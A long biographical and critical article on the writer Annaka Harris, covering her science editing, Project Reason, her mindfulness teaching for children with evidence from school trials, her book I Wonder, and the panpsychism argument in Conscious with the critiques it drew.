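# Annaka Harris: her work as a science editor and writer on consciousness

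## Editing and ghostwriting for scientists

Annaka Harris (born 1976) is an American writer and editor whose subject is consciousness, the felt experience that people have and that much simpler creatures may have too. Before she published a book on it under her own name, she spent about twenty years editing and ghostwriting for scientists, most of them neuroscientists. The main dates of her career are these:

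- about 2000: she starts work as an editor and ghostwriter
- 2007: she and her husband, the author and neuroscientist Sam Harris, found the charity Project Reason
- 2011: she edits his essay *Lying*
- 2013: she publishes *I Wonder*, a children's book about uncertainty
- 2019: she publishes *Conscious*, a short book that became a New York Times bestseller
- 2025: she releases *Lights On*, an audio documentary about consciousness

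Her next book is due out on April 27, 2027, according to its distributor's page, Simon & Schuster's *Unlocking Consciousness*. She has also volunteered for Inner Kids, a secular programme, teaching mindfulness to children, according to HarperCollins' *Annaka Harris Books & Biography*.

### From dance to science writing

Harris's publishers mention no formal scientific training. Her Simon & Schuster author page, *Annaka Harris*, lists only one degree, a bachelor's in fine arts from New York University, where she studied at the Tisch School of the Arts with a dance career in mind. She danced professionally and then ran a photography business before she began working with neuroscientists. In an interview with the online magazine Big Think, she attributed the change to her relationship with Sam Harris, who was doing his PhD in neuroscience when they met.

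Harris began this work around 2000. She told Kat Johnson that she had started about 25 years earlier, in *In “Lights On,” Annaka Harris tackles one of the universe’s great mysteries*, an interview for the audiobook company Audible. The interview accompanied the 2025 documentary. Elsewhere she speaks of about twenty years of such work. Both figures could be right if she did less ghostwriting once she had her own books to write, though Simon & Schuster still describes her as an editor and consultant for science writers.

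Harris had read popular science since childhood, which may have helped her more in editing scientists' work than a degree would have. Scientists who write for the public usually know the material too well to notice where lay readers get lost. An editor from outside the field gets lost in the same places and can point them out before the book is printed.

### What she did for scientists

Harris describes the work as editing, ghostwriting and coaching for talks, all meant to make research accessible to people outside the field. These jobs are credited very differently. An editor works on a draft the scientist has written and may be thanked at the back of the book. A ghostwriter writes text that the scientist publishes as their own, often under a confidentiality agreement. Coaching can improve a talk but leaves almost no record of the coach's work.

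Her clients were mainly neuroscientists, with some physicists. In her interviews with Johnson and Big Think, she names no client except her husband, and her publishers' biographies don't name any others. Her own account is the main evidence for these two decades of work, so most of this career can't be independently checked, including which scientists hired her, how many books or articles she worked on, and how much of the wording in them is hers.

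Harris's interviews for *Lights On* offer some indirect support. She started with scientists she had worked with or had met at conferences, and she says she already knew most of the people she spoke to. This makes it very likely that she had working relationships with neuroscientists, but it doesn't show whom she wrote for or what she wrote. She could just as easily have met some of these people through Sam Harris.

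### Sam Harris's books and the case of *Lying*

Her work on her husband's books is the exception to this anonymity. "I actually was the editor on all of his books," Harris told Johnson, adding that when they first lived together they worked side by side at one desk. Taken literally, her claim includes *The End of Faith* (2004), a bestselling attack on religious belief that won the 2005 PEN Award for Nonfiction, which she would have edited within a few years of starting work as an editor. It also includes *Letter to a Christian Nation*, *The Moral Landscape* and *Free Will*.

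*Lying* is the best-documented book. It is a long essay arguing that people should give up lies almost entirely, including white lies told to spare someone's feelings. In *Is It Wrong to Lie?* (September 15, 2011), Sam Harris announced it as his first ebook, short enough to read in one sitting. He traced its argument to "The Ethical Analyst", an undergraduate course at Stanford in which Professor Ronald A. Howard had students look for lies they could defend, then rebutted their examples.

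In the acknowledgements of his essay *Lying* (2011), Sam Harris writes that the topic was Annaka's idea and that he had been "writing on assignment". He adds that she improves the "content, structure, tone, and syntax" of all his work. Choosing a subject and matching it to a writer is a commissioning editor's job, and an editor can change a book most through its structure. He thanks a separate copy editor, Martha Spaulding, for fine corrections, and his mother and several friends for comments on the draft.

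Her credit was more public in the print edition of *Lying*. The distributor, NewSouth Books, lists the book with "edited by Annaka Harris" directly after the author's name, which is rare for a trade book by a single author. Four Elephants Press published both *Lying* and *I Wonder*.

The best evidence that Harris is a good editor is that, by her own account, scientists kept hiring her for about twenty years, which they would hardly have done if her work had been poor. Her husband's thanks are specific, but they are weak evidence because he is married to her and openly affectionate in them. Thanks from another scientist would count for more, but neither Harris nor her publishers point to any. The essay itself was warmly endorsed by the comedian Ricky Gervais, who called it "quite brilliant", and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who praised its calm logic. But none of the endorsers mentions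 the editing, publishers collect such lines to sell books, and one endorser, the author Tim Ferriss, had also given notes on the draft.

### Project Reason

Project Reason grew partly out of the same wish to bring science to a wider public. The Harrises founded it in 2007, and its website opened in May 2009 under an earlier name, the Reason Project. Sam Harris's launch letter, *The Reason Project Has Launched!* (2009), presented it as a charitable foundation "devoted to spreading scientific knowledge and secular values in society". The single purpose of its projects was to erode "the influence of dogmatism, superstition, and bigotry". The foundation was therefore at least as much a campaign against religious dogma as a science education charity. Its advisory board included the biologists Richard Dawkins and Jerry Coyne, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the novelist Rebecca Goldstein.

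Most of what the public saw of the Reason Project was its website. Hop Studios, which built the site, described its contents in a blog post, *The Reason Project Launches*. The site had an archive of articles on secular values, a forum, and galleries of art and images. Its most unusual part was the Scripture Project, a wiki that held the full text of the Bible, the Quran and the Book of Mormon and let people annotate it. Volunteers were to run the site day to day. Hop Studios called it perhaps the most complex site it had ever made.

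Annaka Harris's share in this is unclear. The launch letter names Sam Harris as co-founder and chief executive and her only as co-founder, and Hop Studios credits him with assembling the advisers and contributors. She may have edited much of the material, since she was an editor by trade, but the launch documents don't describe her duties.

The charity took the name Project Reason within about a year of its launch. ReligionLink's *Project Reason*, an entry in a directory for journalists who cover religion, lists it under atheism and agnosticism and names Sam Harris as chairman. Edge's *Annaka Harris*, her biography on the ideas website, still introduces her first as the charity's co-founder, but the newer biography from Simon & Schuster doesn't mention it. The charity seems to have become a smaller part of her public life as her own writing took over, but it isn't clear whether or when it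 formally closed.

### The notebooks

Harris had wondered since childhood what it was like to be other people, or her cat, and her editing work kept teaching her facts relevant to those questions. Over the years she filled notebooks with what she learned about the brain. She told Johnson she "never thought" she would end up writing about these questions. Writing *Conscious* took a couple of years, but she estimated that the book had been in process for about twenty.

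Harris was struck by how often the brain's workings contradict the way experience seems from the inside. In her example, a person walking down the street seems to see, hear and feel a foot hit the pavement at the same moment. In fact, the signals travel at different speeds and reach the brain at different times, and the brain combines them into a single event, a process neuroscientists call binding. Harris began checking her own experience against findings like this one as she went about her day, and she became more and more convinced that intuitions about the mind are poor guides to how it works.

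Harris's editing also exposed her to both neuroscience and physics. She told Big Think that neuroscientists and physicists weren't sharing ideas, that she often acted as a bridge between them, and that this led her towards writing on consciousness herself. The gap can't have been total, since the physicist Roger Penrose, the best-known exception, had been publishing on consciousness since the late 1980s. But most of her clients may well have stayed within their own discipline, and an editor who works with both groups is well placed to see questions that neither is asking.

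### The problem she took from the work

Harris defines consciousness as felt experience of any kind, however simple. Her definition doesn't require thought, self-awareness, or other features of human minds that many people associate with the word, such as planning and making decisions. She uses a snail as her test case. If a snail feels the ground it moves over, or something faintly like hunger, it is conscious in her sense, even if it never has anything resembling a thought. Nobody yet knows whether snails feel anything.

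This definition raises a question that brain science has not answered, and Harris explains it with the colour blue. When light of a certain wavelength reaches a camera, a connected computer can tell it apart from green light and act on the difference. When the same light reaches a person's eye, the retina sends signals to the brain, and the person can also tell blue from green and act on it. But the person also experiences seeing blue, and hardly anyone supposes that the camera does. The question is why the person has an experience when the camera and computer can do the sorting without one.

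This is the hard problem of consciousness, the name the philosopher David Chalmers gave in the 1990s to the question of why any physical process is accompanied by felt experience. He contrasted it with the "easy" problems of how a brain discriminates between stimuli, directs attention or controls behaviour. Those may take a century to solve, but researchers know what a solution would look like, because each is a question about how a system performs some function. Harris told Johnson that neuroscientists have learned a great deal about which brain states go with which experiences, but still can't say why any brain state comes with an experience at all.

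In her camera example, Harris also says that there is no blue out in the world, only light waves. Some philosophers would dispute that because they think blue is a real property of surfaces, the way those surfaces reflect light. The example holds either way, since the person experiences blue and the camera, on the usual view, does not.

A more serious objection came from Dennett, her adviser at Project Reason. He thought the hard problem was a mistake, and that nothing would be left to explain once science had explained everything a brain does when it sees blue, including why the person insists there is something more. Someone who agrees will say that the person in the camera example simply does far more with the light than the camera does, such as remembering other blues, liking or disliking this one, and talking about it. Harris thinks no list of further functions would answer the question.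 The disagreement is about whether experience is something beyond what a brain does, which an example can illustrate but can't settle.

Most neuroscientists accept that consciousness needs explaining and expect the explanation to be some form of emergence, the view that consciousness arises only when matter is organised in a complex way, as in a brain. On this view, a camera has no conscious experience because it is too simple, or complex in the wrong way. Harris once assumed this too, but came to doubt it. "We have no direct evidence that consciousness arises from complexity," she told Big Think. She compared the belief to the old idea that the Sun goes round the Earth, which people held because it looked that way.

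Harris has a point about direct evidence, since researchers can only detect experience through reports and behaviour, so nobody has watched it appear at some threshold of complexity. But the same limit applies to every rival view, and the emergentist has indirect evidence. Anaesthetics and certain brain injuries seem to abolish experience while leaving the matter of the brain in place, as one would expect if experience depends on how that matter is organised. Harris accepts that human experience tracks the state of the brain, but she is unsure whether anything simpler than a brain has experience of its own.

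The camera example works on newcomers because they already assume that cameras feel nothing, which is one of the intuitions Harris no longer trusts. By the time she spoke to Johnson, she was open to the idea that every physical system has some kind of experience. If so, a camera has experience too, though she would expect it to be so unlike a person's that nobody could imagine it.

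## Teaching mindfulness to children and writing "I Wonder"

Alongside her editing, Harris has taught mindfulness to children since 2005 as a volunteer for Inner Kids. Mindfulness is the practice of noticing what one feels, hears or thinks in the moment without judging it. Inner Kids teaches it through games based on Buddhist meditation, without the religious side. The work suited Harris, who was already filling notebooks with observations about her own experience.

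### Inner Kids

Susan Kaiser Greenland, the programme's founder, was a corporate lawyer who had represented the television networks ABC and CBS. She taught mindfulness in schools as a volunteer, then gave up law to do it full-time. In 2000 she and her husband, the author Seth Greenland, set up a foundation to bring the classes to underserved schools in Los Angeles. The aims, according to her *Inner Kids*, are attention, balance and compassion, roughly in that order. A child who can hold their attention steady can better see what is happening, rather than the story in their head, which helps them stay balanced and treat other people well.

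Flook, Smalley and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of Mindful Awareness Practices on Executive Functions in Elementary School Children*, describe a typical class. It opens with about three minutes of sitting meditation, moves on to games, and ends with about five minutes of meditation lying down. The games get shorter over the course, until the children spend most of each class meditating. In one opening game they sit in a circle and greet each other by eye colour, saying "your eyes look blue today". They say "look" instead of "are" because the point is to observe rather than analyse, and because it avoids arguments about eye colour.

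Little is on record about Harris's own classes. She mentions using bells, drums and shakers for listening exercises, and she always assumes that at least one child in the class has been through trauma or has an abusive adult in their life. It isn't clear how many schools or children she has taught. Kaiser Greenland calls her "one of the very first" to bring secular mindfulness into public schools, but Kaiser Greenland is a close collaborator writing an endorsement, and her foundation was already five years old when Harris joined it.

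### The activity cards

Kaiser Greenland and Harris collaborated on *Mindful Games Activity Cards* (Shambhala, 2017), a boxed deck of 55 games. The games teach six "life skills": focusing, quieting, seeing, reframing, caring and connecting. Focusing is at the centre of the diagram of these skills because the other five depend on steady attention. Each card has a script for the adult, with a suggested age and length. In one game children walk very slowly between two lines about six feet apart and feel each foot touch the floor. In another they put their fingers in a woven finger trap, which tightens when they pull and loosens when they relax.

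The awareness meter is a game for all ages that takes about five minutes. Each child needs a card with blue, yellow and red on it.

1. The adult explains that people feel many different ways, that feelings change during the day, and that no feeling is right or wrong.
2. Everyone takes a breath and notices how they feel.
3. The adult asks a question, such as whether it is easy or hard to sit still right now.
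4. The children answer by pointing: blue for easy, red for hard, yellow for in between.
5. They keep their fingers on the colour so that everyone can see how the others feel, and the adult asks another question.

The game is meant to help children notice a feeling and tell someone about it, even if they couldn't easily put it into words. They also see that the child next to them may feel something else. Kaiser Greenland and Harris tell adults that any answer can go with any colour, so that red doesn't come to mean bad. One weakness is that a child who can see the others' fingers may copy their answers.

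It is hard to tell how much of the deck is Harris's work. The cover credits Kaiser Greenland "with Annaka Harris", and the distributor Penguin Random House's page for *Mindful Games Activity Cards* lists Harris only for "contributions". Kaiser Greenland had developed the programme before Harris joined it, so most of the underlying method is presumably Kaiser Greenland's.

### Evidence from schools

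The most direct evidence on Inner Kids comes from a small trial that Flook and colleagues ran at a university's elementary school in Los Angeles. They randomly assigned 64 children aged seven to nine, half to Inner Kids classes and half to silent reading. The 30-minute classes met twice a week for eight weeks. Teachers and parents filled in an 86-item questionnaire before and after the program on each child's executive function, skills such as planning, switching between tasks and holding back impulses.

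On average, the classes made no detectable difference, but children who started with weak executive function benefited. By the teachers' ratings, children in the weakest quarter who took the classes ended up with better scores than similar children who had read silently, while the two groups looked alike in the other three quarters. This pattern was statistically significant in both the teachers' ratings (p = 0.005) and the parents' (p = 0.02). The researchers had also predicted it from a pilot study with preschoolers, which makes it less likely to be a fluke.

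There are good reasons for caution, though. The weakest quarter of the 64 children was only 16, split between two groups. The teachers knew which children had taken the classes. The parents supposedly didn't, but a seven-year-old would probably tell them about hopping over cushions to a drum. Nobody tested the children directly or checked on them months later. Kaiser Greenland, who designed the programme, also co-wrote the paper.

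The What Works Clearinghouse, the US Education Department's service for rating research, failed the study in 2016 because the researchers hadn't shown that the two groups were equivalent. Its later review, *Effects of mindful awareness practices on executive functions in elementary school children* (2024), gave the study the top rating because it was randomised and lost few children. That rating is for the study's design, not the size of its effect. The review lists one significant result, in the parents' ratings of behaviour, where the Inner Kids group scored 42.40 and the readers 46.22 (lower is better). But most of that gap was there before the first class, when the groups scored 45.19 and 48.32.

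The trial gives some evidence that these games help children who struggle with self-control, but no evidence that they help children in general. It also involved 16 classes with an instructor, which is very different from a parent playing an occasional game from the deck.

A much larger British trial, MYRIAD, had more discouraging results. In *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training*, Kuyken, Ball and colleagues (2022) studied 8,376 pupils aged 11 to 14 in 84 schools. Teachers in 43 schools gave ten mindfulness lessons, and the other 41 schools kept to their usual social and emotional teaching. A year later, the mindfulness pupils were no better off in their risk of depression, behaviour or well-being. The differences were 0.005, 0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary between pupils), and the researchers had planned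 the trial to detect a difference of 0.2.

Kuyken and colleagues also used a later edition of the questionnaire from the Los Angeles trial and again found no average difference in executive function. The mindfulness pupils did slightly worse on five of 28 secondary measures, including hyperactivity. A few such differences would arise by chance with so many measures, but it is worrying that all five went the same way. The pupils gave the lessons 4.7 out of 10 on average, and few practised much at home.

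Jones, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Longer term impact of universal school-based mindfulness training*, followed the same pupils for at least two years and found that these small harms had gone. In the larger of the two intakes, the mindfulness pupils scored one point higher on well-being, about a tenth of a standard deviation. But the researchers had lost touch with 58% of that intake, mainly because of the pandemic, and the difference wasn't significant when they included only pupils with complete data. They concluded that the lessons, as delivered, aren't recommended for this age group.

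MYRIAD doesn't show whether the Inner Kids games work, because its pupils were older, their ordinary schoolteachers gave the lessons, and the curriculum was different, adapted from mindfulness-based cognitive therapy. Still, it is strong evidence against assuming that mindfulness lessons will benefit a whole class. It also casts some doubt on the hope that struggling children gain the most, since the pupils at higher risk of mental health problems were less engaged with the lessons. Other recent results are more positive. In *School-based mindfulness education and children's emotion regulation*, children who took an eight-week course improved more than a control group in both managing their emotions and executive function. Kaiser Greenland and Harris make modest claims for their games, which they describe as educational tools rather than clinical treatment.

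### *I Wonder*

Four Elephants Press published Harris's first book, *I Wonder*, in October 2013. It is a 32-page picture book about a girl named Eva who takes a walk with her mother. They come across gravity, life cycles and the size of the universe, and Eva learns that she can say "I don't know" and that adults have to say it too. PLATO, an organisation that promotes philosophy for children, quotes the mother's explanation in its notice of the book: "When we don't know something, we get to wonder about it."

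Harris believes children learn from the adults around them that not knowing is shameful or frightening. She told an interviewer in HuffPost UK's *The Importance of Teaching Children That 'It's OKAY to Say I Don't Know'* that children who are willing to feel and express uncertainty will spend more time wondering. She regards fear and excitement as "close cousins", so a child who finds infinity alarming could come to enjoy it with a little help. She thinks the most powerful way to teach children to be comfortable with uncertainty is for adults to say "I don't know", and she wrote *I Wonder* for parents as much as for children.

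This shaped how the story opens. In a question-and-answer text on the bookseller BooksCloud's page for *I Wonder*, Harris explains that the mother asks the first question so that Eva will naturally answer "I don't know". The mother immediately reassures her. The book's original title was *I Don't Know*.

Harris chose the questions to cover four kinds of mystery. Gravity is a fundamental force that remains mysterious. People could in principle know how many grains of sand are in the world, but never in practice. Infinity is something people can't intuitively grasp, even if they can handle it mathematically. The last kind is impermanence, which for Harris includes death and the question of why there is anything at all.

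Gravity is the riskiest of these, because the mother tells Eva that no one knows where it comes from. A reader could conclude that scientists know nothing about gravity, when they can predict its effects very precisely. Harris accepted this risk because she needed a mystery that everyone shares, in words simple enough for a very young child, and she saw the line as the start of a conversation. The mother's answer is defensible, since physicists can describe how mass curves space and time but can't explain why.

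A more serious limitation is that most of the questions children ask have answers. When PLATO's reviewer asked a group of third graders what they wondered about, their replies included "What happens when you die?" but also "How is money made?" and "Why do I have buck teeth?" An adult who doesn't know how money is made can look it up. Harris's six aims for the book include asking questions and proposing theories without embarrassment, but not finding out which theory is right. She does call the text a starting point, which leaves that step to the parent.

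Harris wanted the book to suit children from 12 to 18 months. Mighty Girl, a site that recommends books for girls, lists *I Wonder* for ages four to eight, which seems more realistic for a story about gravity and the universe.

The few independent reviews are short and favourable. In *Book Review* (2013), on the blog In the Mouth of Dorkness, a reviewer who rarely covers children's books praised the subject as uncommon and insisted that the book doesn't celebrate ignorance. The reviewer took its message to include trying to find the right answer, which isn't in Harris's list. PLATO's reviewer thought the story could inspire conversations with children. HuffPost UK's interviewer was warmer than either, but had heard about the book from Sam Harris.

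The book also carries endorsements from well-known scientists and writers, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Janna Levin. One endorser, the psychiatrist Daniel Siegel, had contributed to the research on Inner Kids, as Flook and colleagues acknowledge. The endorsements aren't evidence of what children learn from the book, which nobody seems to have tested.

Every reviewer admired John Rowe's illustrations. Harris gave him a concept for each page, and he began by taking photographs as sketches, a method she enjoyed as a former photographer. One photograph, of the mother and daughter dancing in circles, didn't suit the page he had taken it for, but Harris liked it so much that she gave the image its own spread, without any text.

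John Rowe, who illustrated *I Wonder*, is a Californian painter who trained at Art Center College of Design and painted 24 covers for the *Black Stallion* novels, according to Penguin Random House's *John Rowe*. Some catalogues confuse him with another illustrator, John A. Rowe. TheBookSeekers' *I Wonder*, for example, credits him with three awards, including the Bibby Grand Prix, that appear to belong to John A. Rowe.

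### Meditations for the Waking Up app

Harris has since recorded guided meditations for children on Waking Up, her husband's meditation app. *Meditation For Children* lists 21 sessions. Nine are exercises in listening, breathing, looking or walking, and the others include three lessons, two meditations for bedtime and two for soothing uncomfortable feelings. The sessions are all for ages six to ten, though Harris says older children and adult beginners can use them too. For the looking exercises, each child needs a "focus rock", a small stone used only for meditation, which reminds the child how meditating felt last time.

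In *Meditation for Children*, Harris tells parents that requiring a child to meditate is "essentially useless", because a child can sit still for five minutes without meditating and no adult would know. Kuyken and colleagues came to a similar view after MYRIAD, arguing that schools shouldn't make pupils do something they dislike when it has no clear benefit. It is hard to keep meditation voluntary in any programme that teaches a whole class at once.

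Harris also tells parents that the aim isn't to calm a child down. She asks children only to notice and tolerate what they feel, though she would later use meditation as evidence about the self. She warns that paying close attention to a painful feeling can make it worse. When that happens, she says the child should listen to sounds or look at something instead, or stop meditating for a while. Kuyken and colleagues suggested this effect as one possible reason some of their pupils did worse.

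Her advice conflicts with the cards on one point. Several of the recordings are "friendly wishes", in which children silently wish other people well. Harris says children should never have to direct these wishes at a "difficult" person, because some children have someone in their lives who harms them. She considers that practice suitable only for adults. Yet the 2017 deck recommends a game called Friendly Wishes for Difficult People. Either she changed her mind after working on the deck or she and Kaiser Greenland disagreed about that game. The app's advice is safer, since an adult leading a group often can't know which children have someone like that at home.

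## Writing "Conscious" and defending its argument

Harper published *Conscious* on June 4, 2019, after Harris had spent about two years writing it and some twenty years filling notebooks. Much of the 144-page book is about why people's intuitions about consciousness are unreliable. Harris then argues that panpsychism, the view that all matter has consciousness in some form, deserves consideration. She developed this argument in *Consciousness Isn’t Self-Centered* (2020), an essay for the science magazine Nautilus, and in *A Solution to the Combination Problem and the Future of Panpsychism* (2021), a paper in the Journal of Consciousness Studies.

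Harper seems to have expected good sales, since Publishers Weekly's *The On Sale Calendar June 2019* lists the book at 50,000 copies, presumably the planned first printing. Harris's biographies call her a New York Times bestselling author without naming the list or the rank. If it was the hardcover nonfiction list, the book didn't start in the top five, because other titles held those places on June 23, according to LibraryAware's *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2019).

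### Looking for consciousness from outside

In the book, Harris asks whether an observer can tell from outside that something is conscious, and whether consciousness affects behaviour. Most people would say yes to both. They infer that a dog is conscious from its yelp when someone steps on its paw, and they think it yelps because it feels pain.

Behaviour can mislead an observer in both directions. People with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious but can usually move only their eyes, so a visitor could easily take them for unconscious. Plants do many things that would look like awareness in an animal. A Venus flytrap closes when an insect touches its trigger hairs twice within about twenty seconds, so it must keep some trace of the first touch. Few people conclude that it feels the insect. But if a plant can detect, remember and react without feeling anything, these abilities don't show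 that an animal feels anything either.

This is a good argument against relying on behaviour alone, but people have other reasons for thinking that dogs feel pain. A dog has a nervous system much like a human one, including structures that are active when people report pain, while a flytrap has no nerves. The plant cases make it harder to rule out consciousness in plants, without giving any reason to think that plants have it.

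### Whether consciousness affects behaviour

Harris's second question is about causes, and parasites are among her main examples. The single-celled parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* reproduces in cats, and it can make infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats, so they are easier to catch. Harris also draws on her own pregnancies, when she became obsessed with tomatoes and had feelings of panic. A craving that comes from hormones feels like any other craving, so people may also be wrong about where their ordinary desires come from.

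Binding, the process by which the brain combines signals into one event, gives her another reason for doubt. The brain has to wait for the slower signals, so a person becomes aware of an event slightly after the senses have registered it. By then the body may already be reacting. For example, a tennis player facing a fast serve has to begin the return before being fully aware of where the ball is going.

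Harris concludes from cases like these that consciousness seems to be "along for the ride", watching what the brain does without controlling it. Maria Popova quotes the passage in *Consciousness and the Nature of the Universe*, a long, admiring review in The Marginalian. Harris also says that, in theory, few if any human behaviours need consciousness.

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. A parasite can give an animal a desire or take away a fear without the animal knowing why, but that doesn't mean the feeling does nothing. The rat may approach the cat because it no longer feels afraid. The delay from binding is only a fraction of a second, which rules out conscious control of the fastest reactions but leaves time for consciousness to affect a decision that takes a minute.

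Harris makes one exception. She thinks people's experience must be affecting their brains when they talk about the mystery of consciousness, because a system that had never felt anything would have no reason to bring the subject up. Dennett, who rejected the hard problem, would have disagreed. But if Harris is right, the exception is hard to limit to talk about that mystery. Someone who tells a dentist that a tooth hurts is also talking about an experience, as is anyone who says they are hungry or bored, so consciousness would affect a great deal of ordinary behaviour.

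### The illusion of self

If consciousness isn't in charge, who is having the experiences? Harris answers that nobody is, in the sense people usually mean. By the illusion of self, she means that there is no separate inner subject to whom experiences happen.

Harris distinguishes this inner subject from the autobiographical self, the story a person tells about who they are. Hers includes having two daughters and being a good swimmer. If she woke up with amnesia, she would lose that story, but she would still say "I don't know who I am." That "I" is the self she calls an illusion, a single thing with a precise location that does the experiencing.

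Her evidence comes partly from meditation and psychedelic drugs. People who meditate a lot, or take a large enough dose of a drug such as LSD, often report that the sense of being a self disappears while sights, sounds and feelings continue. Harris suspects that binding helps to create the sense of self. Without binding, she writes in a passage quoted in Kirkus Reviews' review of *Conscious*, a person's consciousness would be "like a flow of experiences in a particular location in space".

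She also uses research on split-brain patients. Surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains, usually to treat severe epilepsy. In some experiments, a patient's left hand can pick out an object that the patient has seen but can't name, because the half of the brain that saw it can't speak. This suggests that the contents of one person's mind can be separated from one another.

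All this makes it likely that the brain produces the feeling of being a self and can stop producing it. Most neuroscientists would agree that there is no little observer inside the head. Harris's later argument requires that experiences can occur without belonging to anyone, which is less clear. When a meditator loses all sense of self for ten minutes, the experience still happens to that meditator and not to the person on the next cushion.

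### The case for panpsychism

Harris's case for panpsychism starts from the difficulty of saying when consciousness begins. Most people assume that an embryo of a few dozen cells feels nothing and that a baby feels a great deal. If they are right, experience must appear at some point in between, in matter that had none. Harris finds this change mysterious, however faint the first experience is. Panpsychists avoid the problem by supposing that some form of experience was there all along.

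She also argues that panpsychism is simpler. She quotes the biologist J.B.S. Haldane, who thought scientists should explain complex things by simple ones and therefore expected to find at least rudimentary signs of consciousness "all through the universe". Haldane was objecting to what philosophers now call strong emergence, in which a whole has properties that nobody could predict even from complete knowledge of its parts. But most neuroscientists who expect consciousness to emerge from the brain mean something more ordinary, like the way water is liquid although no single molecule is. Harris needs the hard problem to show that consciousness can't emerge in this ordinary way.

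Harris does not take panpsychism to mean that rocks and spoons have points of view of their own, a claim she regards as "obviously false". She allows that there may be some kind of experience wherever the rock's matter is, but sees no more reason to attribute a mind to the rock than to the rock and the five blades of grass it touches combined. She writes that panpsychism also does not support a neighbour's belief that she can communicate telepathically with her ficus tree. Because of these associations, Harris would like to replace the word "panpsychism", and suggests "intrinsic nature theory" or "intrinsic field theory".

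She admits in *Conscious* that if panpsychism is true, everything will still look and behave exactly as it does now. This makes the view easier to accept, since it doesn't conflict with any known fact about rocks, but no observation of how rocks behave could count in its favour either.

### How reviewers received the book

The early reviews were mostly favourable. Publishers Weekly's *Conscious* (2019) recommended the book as "well worth the mental effort", though its reviewer thought some readers would struggle with the neuroscience. Kirkus Reviews was more reserved and found Harris's discussion of meditation and psychedelics better supported by science than her discussion of panpsychism. In *Annaka Harris on the fundamental mystery of consciousness* (2022), a blogger who had listed seven books on consciousness thought Harris's was the only one that fairly compared most of the main theories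 instead of arguing for one.

The endorsements, which the bookseller Powell's reproduces, are less useful. The psychologist Adam Grant calls the book the clearest and "most compelling explanation" of consciousness he has seen, which is odd because the book is about how nobody has explained consciousness. Another endorser, Rebecca Goldstein, had been on Project Reason's advisory board.

Jerry Coyne was much more critical. In *Panpsychism an interview and a critique* (2020), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True, he called *Conscious* "a good read" but couldn't understand Harris's liking for panpsychism. He thinks its defenders argue from ignorance, reasoning that because scientists can't yet explain consciousness, matter must have had it from the start. He would rather scientists kept working on the problem, and thinks that once they know which brain mechanisms produce consciousness, they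 will have explained it.

Coyne also quotes the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell's criticism of Philip Goff, a philosopher and leading defender of panpsychism. Mitchell's argument applies to Harris too. He points out that the same reasoning would suggest that all matter may be slightly alive, since some matter is alive and nobody knows matter's inner nature. Nobody accepts this, because life comes from how matter is organised, and Mitchell expects the same to be true of consciousness.

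Goff responds to the comparison with life by pointing out that biologists only had to explain things anyone can observe, such as growth and reproduction, whereas nobody can observe another person's experience. This difference weakens the analogy, but it isn't evidence that electrons have experiences, which is what Coyne was asking for.

Harris had not claimed that panpsychism is true, which weakens the charge that she argued from ignorance. In her Nautilus essay, published about six weeks after Coyne's post, she described herself as "split between a brain-based explanation and a panpsychic one". She was convinced only that panpsychism was a serious possibility, though she later moved closer to the view that consciousness is fundamental.

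### The combination problem

Many philosophers who take panpsychism seriously hesitate to accept it because of the combination problem, the objection that panpsychists can't explain how many tiny experiences make up one mind. The psychologist William James imagined giving twelve men one word each from a twelve-word sentence. However close together the men stand and however hard each thinks of his word, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. The particles in a brain seem to be in the same position as the twelve men, yet a person has a single experience.

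Harris thinks the problem comes from a mistake about the self. She made the argument briefly in *Conscious* and then at more length in the essay and the paper. It runs as follows:

1. The combination problem asks how many small subjects of experience could merge into one large subject.
2. A "subject" is just the self in its most basic form.
3. The self is an illusion.
4. So there are no subjects, large or small. There is only consciousness and its content, meaning whatever is felt at a given place, which depends on the matter there.
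5. Matter can combine, and its content can change as a result, but consciousness itself never combines. The problem therefore doesn't arise.

Harris illustrates this by comparing consciousness to spacetime. Spacetime is everywhere, matter affects its shape, and physicists don't usually think of it as small pieces that have to be joined together. Consciousness might likewise be a continuous field, with the matter in each region determining what is felt there. The comparison is only a sketch, because physicists have equations for how much a given mass curves spacetime, and Harris has nothing similar for what a given arrangement of matter would feel like. She accepts that nobody is close to a working theory.

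She tests the idea with a thought experiment she discussed with the neuroscientist Christof Koch, in which surgeons connect her brain to his as thoroughly as the halves of a single brain are connected. Harris thinks the content of consciousness would simply expand until both sets of memories, fears and abilities were available together, so there would be no puzzle about whether a new Christof-Annaka person had appeared or what had happened to the original two. She compares this to opening one's eyes, when trees and sky appear in experience and nobody supposes that a new subject has been created.

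### Unity without a self

The trouble with Harris's solution is that experiences seem to be unified whether or not a self has them. Someone at a concert sees the violinist's bow move and hears the note in a single experience. If instead a deaf person saw the bow and a blind person heard the note, the sight and the sound would both occur, but in separate experiences. Something must distinguish the two cases, and one can describe the difference without mentioning a self.

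Chalmers (2016) discusses this difficulty in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, a survey he wrote before Harris's essay. He calls panpsychism an exciting and promising view, but argues that even someone who denies that subjects exist will presumably accept that experiences come in bundles or streams. They would then have to explain how several small streams make up one larger stream, and he doubts that this is much easier than explaining how subjects combine.

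Binding explains how the brain coordinates sights and sounds so that a person can respond to them as one event. A panpsychist still has to explain why the experiences of billions of separate particles become one experience when the brain does this.

Harris suggests that content is shared across large regions when the matter in them is intricately connected, and otherwise stays within small ones. This is the right kind of answer, but it needs a rule for which connections count. Chalmers shows why such a rule is hard to find. If the ordinary physical relations between particles were enough to join their experiences, they would probably join everything in the universe into one experience. If those relations aren't enough, it is hard to see why experiences would get larger than a particle's.

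Harris might be helped by the philosophers Barry Dainton and Gregory Miller's proposal that small experiences form a larger mind when they are "co-conscious", meaning experienced together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Solutions to the Subject-Summing Problem* raises the possibility that experiences belong to one subject because they occur together, rather than occurring together because they belong to one subject, as people usually assume. Harris could accept this and treat the subject as just a name for the group of experiences. She would still need to say which physical arrangements make experiences co-conscious.

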